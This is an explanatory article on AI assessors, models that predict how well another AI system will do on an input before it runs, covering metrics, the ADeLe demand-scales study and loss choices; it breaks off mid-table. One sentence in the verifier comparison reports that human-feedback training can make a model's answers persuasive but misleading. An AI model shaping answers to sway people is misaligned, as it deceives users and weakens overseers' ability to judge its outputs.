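# AI assessors: predicting how well another AI system will do before it runs

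## What an assessor is, and how it differs from a verifier

An AI assessor is a predictive model that estimates how well another AI system, called the subject system, will do on a particular input before that system runs on it. The input is called an instance, and could be a prompt for a language model, a household for a model that forecasts energy use, or a journey for a self-driving car. Assessors address a gap in the usual way of evaluating AI, which is to run a system on a test set and average the results. If a system is 90% accurate on the test set, a user still doesn't know whether its next answer will be correct.

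*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a 2026 journal article by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show that systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. All six cars average 62.5%. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is and car B's on how foggy it is, so a passenger with a map and a weather forecast can tell fairly well which trips to avoid. The passenger needs both facts to predict the failures of cars C and D. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either, so the passenger has little beyond the average to predict them with.

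### The definition

*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the assessor in the "blue sky" track of the AAAI conference on AI. The title plays on the basic machine learning rule that a model's score is meaningless if it has trained on its own test questions. The assessor is a second model that trains on the record of where the subject system succeeded and failed, while the subject system itself never trains on its test questions. The paper attributes many of AI's problems to poor assessment of how systems behave and proposes that every deployed AI system have its own assessor.

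Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, set out the definition as a formula:

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π (pi) is a description of the subject system, such as its name, size or design, and μ (mu) is a description of the instance. R(π, μ) is the score the system gets when it runs on that instance, and r is one possible score. The vertical bar means "given", Pr means "the probability that", and the hat over the R marks an estimate. The whole expression gives the estimated probability of each possible score for this system on this instance.

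The estimate is a probability distribution over possible scores because a system can do well on an instance once and badly the next time. A language model may sample a different answer, and a self-driving car may meet different traffic. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the distribution reduces to one number, the probability of success. If the score is continuous, such as the squared error of an energy forecast, an assessor can instead predict a single value.

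For example, π might describe a self-driving car and μ the drive its owner has planned for tonight, including the route and the weather. Before the drive starts, the assessor can give the owner the probability that the car will arrive safely.

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) lists the properties that distinguish assessors. An assessor is external, meaning it is a separate model from the system it assesses, so an outside auditor can build one. Separation also avoids a conflict that Zhou and colleagues see in training a system to predict its own success, where improving its performance may worsen its estimates of that performance, or the reverse.

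An assessor is also anticipatory, meaning that it needs neither the subject system's output on a new instance nor the ability to run the system. It is trained on evaluation records, which are the scores kept from earlier tests of the system. Those tests still have to be run, so the assessor only spares users from running the system on new instances.

The records can come from many subject systems, with π identifying each one. A single assessor can therefore cover a group of models and use evidence that no single model has. For example, if stronger systems failed on similar instances, a weaker one may well fail too. An assessor can also learn from any chosen measure, including toxicity scores as easily as squared errors, whereas a language model may give well-calibrated probabilities for the next word without estimating how toxic its text will be. Paul (2024), in *Assessor Feedback Mechanism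 for Machine Learning Model*, repeats the original proposal's requirement that assessors be granular, with a separate prediction for each instance.

Some of these properties are ideals. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write that an assessor is "ideally independent". *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests assessors on language models, allows an assessor to use the subject system's internal activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes the prompt. Using them requires starting the subject system, though that system can stop before any answer appears. The benchmark does not allow an assessor to use any of the output, and this rule separates assessors from verifiers.

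### Who can estimate what, and when

Several other methods estimate whether an AI system is right, but they do so at different times and therefore with different information. Each use of a system has four stages: the instance arrives, the system runs, it produces an output, and the outcome becomes known.

| Moment | Method | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Instance arrives | Assessor | The instance, a description of the subject system, past scores of this and other systems |
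| Instance arrives | Out-of-distribution detector | The instance and the subject system's training data |
| System runs | Self-confidence before answering | The instance, as the subject system has processed it |
| Output appears | Self-confidence after answering | The instance, the system's reasoning and its answer |
| Output appears | Ordinary reject option | The instance, the output and usually the system's confidence in it |
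| Output appears | Verifier | The instance and the output |
| Outcome becomes clear | None needed | The actual score, which can become a new evaluation record |

Zhou and colleagues grant that a verifier has an easier task than an assessor because it can see the output, especially when judging safety. But the subject system must run first, which costs money and is sometimes dangerous in itself. A filter can delete a toxic paragraph before anyone reads it, but checking the output of a self-driving car after a crash is too late to prevent the harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that outputs can mislead. Training on human feedback can make a model's answers more persuasive to people, and an assessor that never reads an answer can't be swayed by it.

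Because an assessor makes its prediction before the system runs, it can't distinguish between runs on the same prompt. Suppose a language model answers a prompt ten times and is right six times. The best possible assessor would give every answer the same 0.6 probability of being correct, while a good verifier, which sees the answers, could pick out the four wrong ones.

*CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in reasoning models, distinguishes a model's confidence before it reasons from its confidence afterwards. The first can only concern whether the model will solve the prompt, while the second concerns whether the answer it gave is correct. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a confidence estimate was ready within 25 to 44 milliseconds when the model only had to encode the prompt, but took tens to hundreds of seconds when it had to write a response first. A model's early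 confidence is similar to an assessor's prediction, but it comes from the subject system's own processing, without the results of other systems.

Some predictors read part of a run while it is still going. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that, for coding agents, such predictors mostly learn how hard the issue is and how capable the model is, neither of which depends on the run.

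The reject option is much older. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work from 1970 on models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Usually the model makes its prediction first, and a second component, the rejector, then accepts or discards it, often based on the model's confidence. The paper also describes a "separated" rejector, which filters instances before the model receives them. Like an assessor, it acts before the model runs, but it shares no information with the model, so engineers typically use it only to catch novel instances, meaning those too unlike the training data.

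An out-of-distribution detector flags instances that are far from the system's training data, so it misses failures on familiar ones. Systems can fail on familiar instances where two categories overlap, for example, or where the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. Hendrickx and colleagues call the refusal of such cases ambiguity rejection. An assessor learns from the system's actual failures, so it can detect both kinds. But it can also struggle with truly novel instances, because its evaluation records may contain nothing similar.

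### Measuring the predictions

Suppose that an assessor gives probabilities of safe arrival for five journeys, and the car then makes all five.

| Journey | Predicted probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 (safe) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 (safe) | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 (failed) | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 (safe) | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 (failed) | 0.09 |

Discrimination is the ability to rate successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Three successes and two failures make six pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher prediction in all of them except the pair of journeys 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

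Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The five predictions average 0.6 and three of the five journeys ended safely, so they agree, but only on average. A proper check requires enough journeys to see whether about 90% of those rated 0.9 ended safely, about 80% of those rated 0.8, and so on.

The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 0.86 / 5 = 0.172. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The score should be compared with a baseline. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an assessor that ignores the instance and always predicts the success rate q scores q(1 − q). Here that is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the example assessor does better than the baseline. For a car that succeeds on 95% of journeys, the baseline scores 0.0475, even though it can't distinguish the journeys that will succeed from those that will fail.

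An assessor can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. If it halved all five predictions, their order would stay the same and the AUROC would remain at 0.83. But the average prediction would fall to 0.3 against an observed 0.6, and the Brier score would rise to 0.283, worse than the constant guess. Someone who wants to drop the riskiest tenth of journeys needs only a ranking, but someone who will accept at most a 1% risk also needs calibrated predictions. For continuous scores, Tešić and colleagues recommend standard regression measures, such as mean squared error.

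### Earlier relatives

Predicting performance without running anything was an established practice before 2022. Its oldest branch is algorithm selection, which *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) traces to a 1976 paper by Rice. Programs that solve hard search problems tend to have different strengths, and Kerschke (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, credits choosing a program separately for each problem with major improvements in fields such as automated planning. Running every candidate to find the best would defeat the purpose, so most selectors learn what *Run2Survive* (2020) calls a surrogate model, a function that predicts an algorithm's performance on a given instance. This is formally almost an assessor, but its purpose is narrower. A selector only needs to put the best algorithm first, so its estimates can all be too high as long as that algorithm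 still ranks first. Research continues, and Shavit is working on better features and models for this kind of prediction in *Next Generation of Empirical Performance Prediction*.

Assessors have precedents in machine learning. In *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, Argamon (2001) trained a "referee" for each classifier to describe where that classifier is reliable, then used the most reliable classifier for each case. In *Delegating Classifiers*, Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo had a first classifier keep the examples it could handle and pass the difficult ones to a second. Because the first classifier itself determines which examples are difficult, this method is closer to self-confidence. Hernández-Orallo co-authored the assessor proposal eighteen years later.

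The closest parallel to the division between assessors and verifiers comes from search engines. Query performance prediction estimates how good a query's results will be when no human has judged them. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) describes an early method from 2002, the Clarity Score, which measures how ambiguous a query is by comparing its language with that of the whole collection. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) divides current methods into pre-retrieval ones, which use only features of the query such as its length and the rarity of its words, and post-retrieval ones, which examine the results. According to *iQPP* (2023), post-retrieval methods are usually more effective but less efficient. One would expect verifiers to differ from assessors in the same way, though evidence from search engines does not prove that they do for AI systems in general.

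### Predictable AI

Zhou and colleagues place assessors within a wider field they call Predictable AI, which studies how far people can anticipate the performance, safety and other key indicators of AI systems. The predictions range from how a single car journey will go to the state of the technology years ahead. The predictor may be a human, the system itself or an external model, such as an assessor.

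The field tries to predict how well a system will do, rather than exactly what it will do. A passenger needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, and nobody could predict every turn of the wheel anyway. Zhou and colleagues argue that predicting success is easier than predicting behaviour, because much of the detail in behaviour is random and can be ignored. But success can be hard to predict even when behaviour is simple. Their example is a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department. Anyone can predict what it will do, but predicting when it will be right requires working out where each complaint belongs, which is the task the program was supposed to do.

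They define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected loss, such as the Brier score, that any predictor from a chosen family can reach. Unpredictability therefore depends on the family. For example, simple statistical models can predict cars A and B from one input and cars C and D only from two, but they can't predict E and F with one or two inputs. A system may be unpredictable because nobody has yet found the right features, or because the outcome is partly random, in which case no assessor can remove the remaining error.

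Zhou and colleagues want predictability to take priority over performance. Judging systems on predictability alone would favour one that always fails, since its failures are perfectly predictable. They acknowledge this and propose judging each system together with its assessor, on both the system's performance and how well the assessor predicts it.

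## How an assessor is built from test results

An assessor is an ordinary machine learning model trained on evaluation records. Each record contains a description of a system, a description of an instance and the score the system got on that instance. Building an assessor takes five steps: collecting the records, describing the systems and instances in numbers, setting some records aside for testing, training a model on the rest, and applying it to new instances. The numerical descriptions and the choice of test records need the most care.

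### Evaluation records

The invented records below show two language models answering the same three questions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size. The two demand columns rate how much reasoning and knowledge each question requires, from 0 to 5.

| System | Parameters | Question | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
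| Model A | 3 billion | Q1, a simple sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 70 billion | Q1, a simple sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model A | 3 billion | Q2, a point of tax law | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 billion | Q2, a point of tax law | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Model A | 3 billion | Q3, a long logic puzzle | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 billion | Q3, a long logic puzzle | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the formula for an assessor, π is the parameter count, μ is the two demand ratings, and r is the score. From thousands of such rows, a learning algorithm could learn that the larger model can answer questions that need specialist knowledge and that neither model can answer questions that need hard reasoning. For a new question about inheritance law, rated 2 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge, the assessor might estimate a 0.8 chance of success for Model B and 0.2 for Model A.

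The same layout suits other systems. For a self-driving car, the instance columns could hold the length of the route, the number of junctions and the weather forecast. Instance columns may only hold information available before the run, which excludes the rain that actually fell and the length of a language model's answer. An assessor trained with that information would do well in testing, but the information would be missing when someone needed a prediction.

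The records also need a score for every instance, but AI evaluations often report only averages. For *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) took the results of 30 language models from HELM-Lite, a public collection of tests that gives results for each question. They also ran 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 reasoning questions and released the results.

### Splitting the records

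An assessor needs results from questions the subject system never trained on. Models usually do better on examples they have studied, so an assessor built from results on the subject's training data would learn from too few failures and predict too many successes. The same problem occurs when benchmark questions leak into a language model's training data, as they sometimes do.

The developer then divides the records into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the assessor, and a test set for measuring the final version. When the records cover several systems, all the rows about one question must go into the same set, because splitting the rows at random can leak information about the test questions into the training set.

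Suppose ten models answer the same 100 questions, producing 1,000 records. All ten models solve the same half of the questions, none of them solves the other half, and nothing in the wording shows which half a question belongs to. If a developer puts a random fifth of the records in the test set, the training set will still have about eight records for each question. An assessor that only memorises which questions are solvable will then rank the test records perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. On questions that no model has answered yet, its AUROC will be 0.5 because it can't tell which ones are solvable. The developer would measure that 0.5 by putting all ten records for each question in either the training set or the test set.

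Near-duplicates leak in the same way. Two questions that differ only in their numbers belong in the same set, and so do two records of the same household if the assessor will be used on new households. In general, the split should imitate the assessor's future use. To check whether an assessor works for new systems, the developer must also hold back some systems entirely and test it only on their results for held-back questions. For the reasoning questions, Pacchiardi and colleagues made this test demanding by training on results from older OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5, and testing on results from four versions of GPT-4.

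They also ran out-of-distribution tests by holding back whole kinds of question, for example training without any arithmetic and testing on arithmetic alone. A random split of questions gives an in-distribution test, which is easier because every test question closely resembles some questions in the training set.

### Describing an instance

The most direct way to describe an instance is with hand-chosen features. For a car journey, these might be the number of bends or the chance of fog. For text, the traditional choices are readability scores based on word and sentence length, but these were designed for human readers. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried eleven richer features, including negation, vocabulary, uncertainty and the amount of reasoning. They defined a scale for each feature and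 had GPT-4 rate the instances, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

The target was a question's difficulty, defined as the share of models that got it wrong, rather than the success of any one model. The features explained between 68% and 83% of the variance in difficulty on parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. But on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the R² was −0.07, slightly worse than predicting the average difficulty every time. Hand-made features can only work if their designer has thought of what makes the task hard, and the difficulty of an LSAT question apparently doesn't come from its language.

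An embedding avoids the need to choose. It is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An assessor can learn that the subject system fails on a cluster of questions with similar embeddings, though people can't interpret the individual numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared a modern OpenAI embedding with older methods, such as averaging one vector per word or counting words. The OpenAI embedding was usually best on familiar kinds of question, and its first 1,024 numbers did as well as all 3,072. However, the embedding often did worse than the older word vectors on unfamiliar kinds.

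A developer can also fine-tune a small pretrained language model on the raw text. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a probability of success, then continues training on the evaluation records. By 2022, a small model trained this way could predict the failures of much larger ones on data-wrangling tasks. This approach can pick up details of wording that a fixed embedding loses, but it takes far more compute to train and is just as hard to interpret.

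The fourth option is to rate each instance's demands on any system that attempts it, using scales meant to apply to every task. The demand columns in the invented table are a small example.

### The general scales study

The largest test of demand ratings is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. They wrote 18 rubrics that define each level of a scale and illustrate it with examples. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life.

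The last two scales cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, where a system could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer, since ten easy sums in one question leave more room for error than one. All 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or more". A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

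For example, a puzzle of the form "all A are B, some B are C, no C are D" might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling minds. A story in which a character looks for a marble that someone else has moved might get the reverse.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The resulting collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To check the ratings, five authors rated 900 instances, with three people rating each, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before the discussion.

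Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on every instance. The models' success rates ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 84% for o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. Two language models graded the answers, and 98 of 100 manually checked grades were correct.

For each of the 15 subject models, they trained three kinds of assessor:

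- a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on the 19 demand features;
- a random forest on GloVe embeddings, which average one fixed vector per word;
- a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the raw text.

Besides AUROC, they measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual success rate. If the predictions in a bin average 0.85 and 80% of the instances succeed, the gap is 0.05. The overall error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of instances in each bin.

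The assessors were tested in three ways. The in-distribution test split the instances into ten parts and used an assessor trained on nine of them to predict results on the remaining one, repeating this for each part. The new-task test excluded entire tasks from training, so an assessor might face physics questions after training on chemistry questions from the same benchmark. The new-benchmark test excluded an entire benchmark, so its format and style were also new to the assessor.

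| Assessor input | In distribution: AUROC (calibration error) | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.747 (0.038) |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Raw text, fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These are averages over the 15 models in which more accurate models count for more. The demand-level figures come from the supplement to the *Nature* version, except for the first calibration error. That figure and the two lower rows come from the 2025 preprint. Where both versions give a figure, they differ by 0.002 at most. (Two captions in the supplement appear to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks; the table above follows the preprint's labels.)

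On questions like those it was trained on, the demand-based assessor ranks instances no better than the fine-tuned LLaMA does, but it is better calibrated and much faster to train. Training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for LLaMA. The demand-based assessor ranks better on new benchmarks, where it gave a success a higher prediction than a failure in about three out of four pairs, while the embedding-based assessor did no better than guessing. For GPT-4o, the embedding-based assessor had an AUROC of 0.398, meaning that failures tended to get higher predictions than successes.

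Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to spurious features. An embedding mostly reflects what a question is about, so an assessor can learn that a system tends to fail chemistry questions just because those in the training set happened to be hard. This pattern would mislead the assessor on an easy chemistry benchmark. A demand level is supposed to mean the same thing on every benchmark, so what the assessor learns from one should carry over to the next.

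### How much the scales themselves contribute

The comparison with embeddings is less conclusive than it appears in the table, because GloVe is an old and simple method. A modern embedding might have done better, although the OpenAI embeddings in the 2024 study also failed on many unfamiliar kinds of question. The fine-tuned LLaMA is the stronger baseline, and it did worse by about 0.055 on new benchmarks.

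The method needs a capable rater, but it doesn't have to be GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the most predictable of the 15 subjects, with an in-distribution AUROC of 0.88. That could be because it rated questions as hard when it found them hard itself. But when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead, the averages hardly changed (0.835, 0.809 and 0.739), and GPT-4o remained the most predictable subject. Ratings from the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B gave lower averages of 0.803, 0.764 and 0.714.

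It is less clear that it needs 18 scales. The supplement reports what happens with other sets of features:

| Features | In distribution | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most informative | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Everything except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
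| One overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On new benchmarks, six features predict almost as well as nineteen. GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty, used alone, achieves about four-fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. Zhou and colleagues warn against discarding scales on this evidence, because the most useful ones differ between model families and would probably differ for other benchmarks. That is reasonable, but it means the full set is justified more by its value for explanation and its in-distribution accuracy than by how well it predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks.

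In the third row, three features that involve no ability predict a good part of success and failure: whether the model could have seen the question before, how long the question takes and how easily the model can guess the answer. This is awkward for the benchmarks, because their scores partly reflect things other than ability.

On new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor was also worse at predicting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 in distribution to 0.710, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since an assessor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. They also think the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered. They expect wider coverage to bring the assessor's results on new benchmarks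 closer to the in-distribution level, but haven't yet tested this.

This test also used cleaner questions than an assessor would get in deployment. Zhou and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the source, then dropped about 12% of the remainder because the two graders didn't agree clearly on GPT-4o's answers. This filtering makes sense for measuring abilities, but real users also ask ambiguous questions.

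### Predicting from an ability profile

The scales also allow a prediction without training a classifier. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the demand level, using only instances where no other demand is higher. They fit a falling S-shaped curve and define the model's ability as roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. LLaMA-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike an average score, this number should stay about the same if someone adds more hard questions to the test.

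Abilities and demands are then on the same scale, and the difference between them can be turned into a probability with the logistic function:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is the ability and d the demand. If they are equal the result is 0.5, and if the demand is two levels higher it is about 0.12. To get one prediction from all 18 scales, Zhou and colleagues combine the 18 values with the chance of a lucky guess, using a type of average that gives extra weight to low values:

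S = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is the ordinary average. As r falls, the lowest values matter more, which makes sense because one missing ability can be enough to cause failure. The best ranking came from r = 0.25, with an average AUROC of 0.757. Calibration was poor, with an error of 0.106.

A small example suggests why the trained assessor predicts better than the formula. Take a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an instance with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues use this case to illustrate a predictable failure, since the second ability is two levels too low. The four logistic values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Combining just these four with r = 0.25 gives 0.57, so the formula narrowly predicts success. An average always lets strengths make up for a weakness to some extent, whereas a random forest can learn that a certain shortfall means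 the model will fail. The formula is easier to explain to a user, who can see which ability fell short.

### One assessor for many systems

Each assessor in the table of results was specific, meaning it covered one subject model. A generic assessor covers several and takes a description of the system as an extra input. The simplest description is a name. Zhou and colleagues trained a single assessor on the results of all 15 models, with the model's identity as a twentieth feature, and its AUROCs were 0.838, 0.812 and 0.735. Training on fifteen times as much data brought almost no benefit, and the single assessor did slightly worse than separate assessors on new benchmarks. A name also gives the assessor no information about a system that isn't in the records yet.

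A model's size is more informative, because an assessor can learn how performance changes as models grow. Schellaert and colleagues had earlier built assessors for more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that these assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did and worked across models of different sizes. But they also list the study among those whose assessors generalized poorly to unfamiliar data. Many companies no longer publish the size of their models, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in ability.

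Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore described each model by its behaviour. They chose about 100 reference questions and recorded which ones a model got right as a list of ones and zeros. The generic assessor took this list together with either the embedding of a new question or its similarity to each reference question. They trained it on the results of older models. To cover a new model, a developer only has to run it on the reference questions and give the assessor the resulting list. If the model failed on reference questions similar to the new one, as earlier models with the same weakness did, the assessor can predict another failure.

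On familiar kinds of question, this method always did worse than a specific assessor, but usually by a small margin. It matched or beat two simpler methods in almost every case, one using only the new model's 100 results and the other using only the earlier models' results. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried several ways of picking an informative set of reference questions, but a random 100 did about as well. Using more than 100 brought little further improvement.

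A fair estimate of the reduction is about thirtyfold, from 3,000 results for each new model to 100. The specific assessors for the reasoning questions had about 26,000 results for each new model, including those for validation, but in a separate check, specific assessors trained on 3,000 questions did almost as well as those trained on the full set.

The method was unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran seven tests on kinds of question left out of training, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. In four of them, the generic assessor did worse than at least one of the simpler methods, probably because it had fitted its training questions too closely. Even the specific assessors did badly in some tests, although they had thousands of results from the model they were predicting.

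They suggested two explanations: the embeddings may have missed what makes questions hard, or language models may be inherently unpredictable on new material. They leaned towards the second. The later results with demand levels favour the first, since changing only how the questions were described raised the AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.48 to 0.75 for the same models and questions. This doesn't settle the matter, because the two studies used different models, questions and embeddings, but it suggests that part of the apparent unpredictability came from the features. An obvious next step would be to combine demand levels for the questions with reference results for the models.

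### What a new system costs

Evaluation records describe one version of a system, and versions don't last long. In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew the older models used in the 2024 study, before the paper came out. When a provider replaces a model, the old records may no longer reflect where the new one fails, so a specific assessor needs new results. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running a model on all of ADeLe takes from a few hours of graphics processor time for a small model to thousands for a large one. A reduced version with 6,179 instances, which leaves out most of the near-duplicates, cuts this to about a third with a slight loss of precision. Training the assessor afterwards takes almost no computing time. A generic assessor with reference questions needs only about 100 runs of the new model, if that model is similar enough to earlier ones and the questions are of a familiar kind.

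Demand levels also add a running cost. A benchmark only has to be rated once for all models, but in live use each new prompt must be rated before the assessor can predict anything. A capable language model has to read the prompt and apply the rubrics, which could easily cost more than letting a small subject model answer. That may be acceptable when a failure would be dangerous or the subject system is very expensive to run. An assessor meant to save money on cheap queries would do better with an embedding, or with a few features that a small model can rate.

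Better models also make the existing test questions less useful for building an assessor, which learns from contrasts between success and failure. o1 failed about 2,500 of the 16,108 instances. A model that succeeded on 98% would fail about 320, spread over 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues plan for this by extending the scales with a second rubric, which divides questions now rated "5 or more" into levels from 5 to 10. Someone still has to find or write those harder questions, and establish the right answers, before a new model can be tested on them.

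## Which loss to train on: the energy consumption example

Most of the evaluation records described so far hold a score of 1 or 0. When the subject system estimates a quantity, its errors vary in size, and the developer has to choose how to turn each error into the number that the assessor will learn to predict. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues introduce this choice with the example of an energy company that uses a model to estimate households' daily energy consumption. The company bases recommendations to customers on these estimates, but wants to send them only where the estimate is likely to be good. It measures the quality of an estimate by squared error, the square of the difference between estimated and actual consumption. An assessor predicts the squared error for each household, and the company contacts those with a low predicted error.

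The simplest option is to train the assessor on squared errors, but the developer could also train it on another loss and convert its predictions into squared errors with a formula. For example, the assessor could learn to predict the size of the error in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and the company could square its predictions. Squared error is then the target loss, and the size of the error is the proxy loss. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether training on a proxy loss can give better predictions than training on the target loss. The energy company is their illustration, and none of the datasets in their experiment concerns energy.

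### The losses and scores

Each regression loss starts from the error e, which is the estimate minus the actual value. If the model estimates 12 kWh and the household uses 10, e is 2. The study uses three losses, each with a sign that shows whether the estimate was too high or too low:

- simple error: e
- squared error: e × |e|
- logistic error: 2 / (1 + exp(−B × e)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / (mean absolute error)

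Here |e| is the error without its sign, and exp is the exponential function. The unsigned version of each loss drops the minus sign, which gives |e| (usually called the absolute error) for the simple error and e² for the squared error.

The constant B adjusts the logistic error to the scale of the problem. An error equal to the subject system's mean absolute error always gets a logistic error of 0.5, whether the unit is kilowatt-hours or dollars. With a mean absolute error of 2 kWh, B is about 0.55 and the unsigned losses are as follows:

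| Absolute error (kWh) | Squared error | Logistic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.98 |

When the error doubles from 4 to 8 kWh, the squared error quadruples, but the logistic error, which can never exceed 1, rises by less than a quarter. To convert a predicted logistic error L into a squared error, the developer calculates the absolute error as (1/B) × ln((1 + L) / (1 − L)) and squares it. The formula fails if L is 1 or more. Some kinds of assessor can predict such values, so the developer needs to cap predictions below 1.

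For classification, the study scores the probability r that the subject system gave to the class that turned out to be correct. With two classes, the three scores are:

- logarithmic: ln r
- quadratic: −2r² + 4r − 1
- spherical: r / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

Higher is better for all three scores. They are proper scoring rules, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. The quadratic score equals 1 − 2(1 − r)², which is another form of the Brier score.

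| Probability given to the correct class | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.96 | 0.01 |

The quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. When r falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the quadratic and spherical scores hardly change, while the logarithmic score doubles in size and has no lower limit.

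### The experiment

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used ten regression and ten classification datasets, all tables of numbers and categories. The regression tasks included predicting California house prices, the popularity of songs, the cost of software projects and the severity of Parkinson's symptoms. The classification tasks covered topics including credit card fraud, diabetes and chess endgames.

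On each dataset, the researchers trained 255 subject models: single decision trees and four kinds of model that combine many trees, with varied tree depth, number of trees and learning rate. Each model trained on 70% of the data and made predictions for the other 30%. The results on that 30% became the evaluation records, with the model's settings as the description of the system. They then split the records 70/30 to train and test the assessors, keeping all the records of an instance on the same side.

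For each pair of losses, they trained two assessors on the same records. One learned the target loss directly. The other learned the proxy loss, and they converted its predictions to the target loss. For regression, they repeated the comparison with four kinds of assessor: XGBoost (a widely used method that builds many small decision trees in sequence), linear regression, Bayesian ridge regression and a neural network. For classification, they used XGBoost.

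They judged each assessor by the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the actual losses, which compares the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. The correlation is 1 if the assessor puts all the instances in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. They resampled the test results many times to get a 95% confidence interval for each correlation. If the two assessors' intervals overlapped, the dataset was a tie and scored 0. Otherwise it scored +1 if the proxy assessor did better and −1 if it did worse, so the total over ten datasets can range from −10 to +10.

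These are some of the totals for XGBoost:

| Proxy loss | Target loss | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
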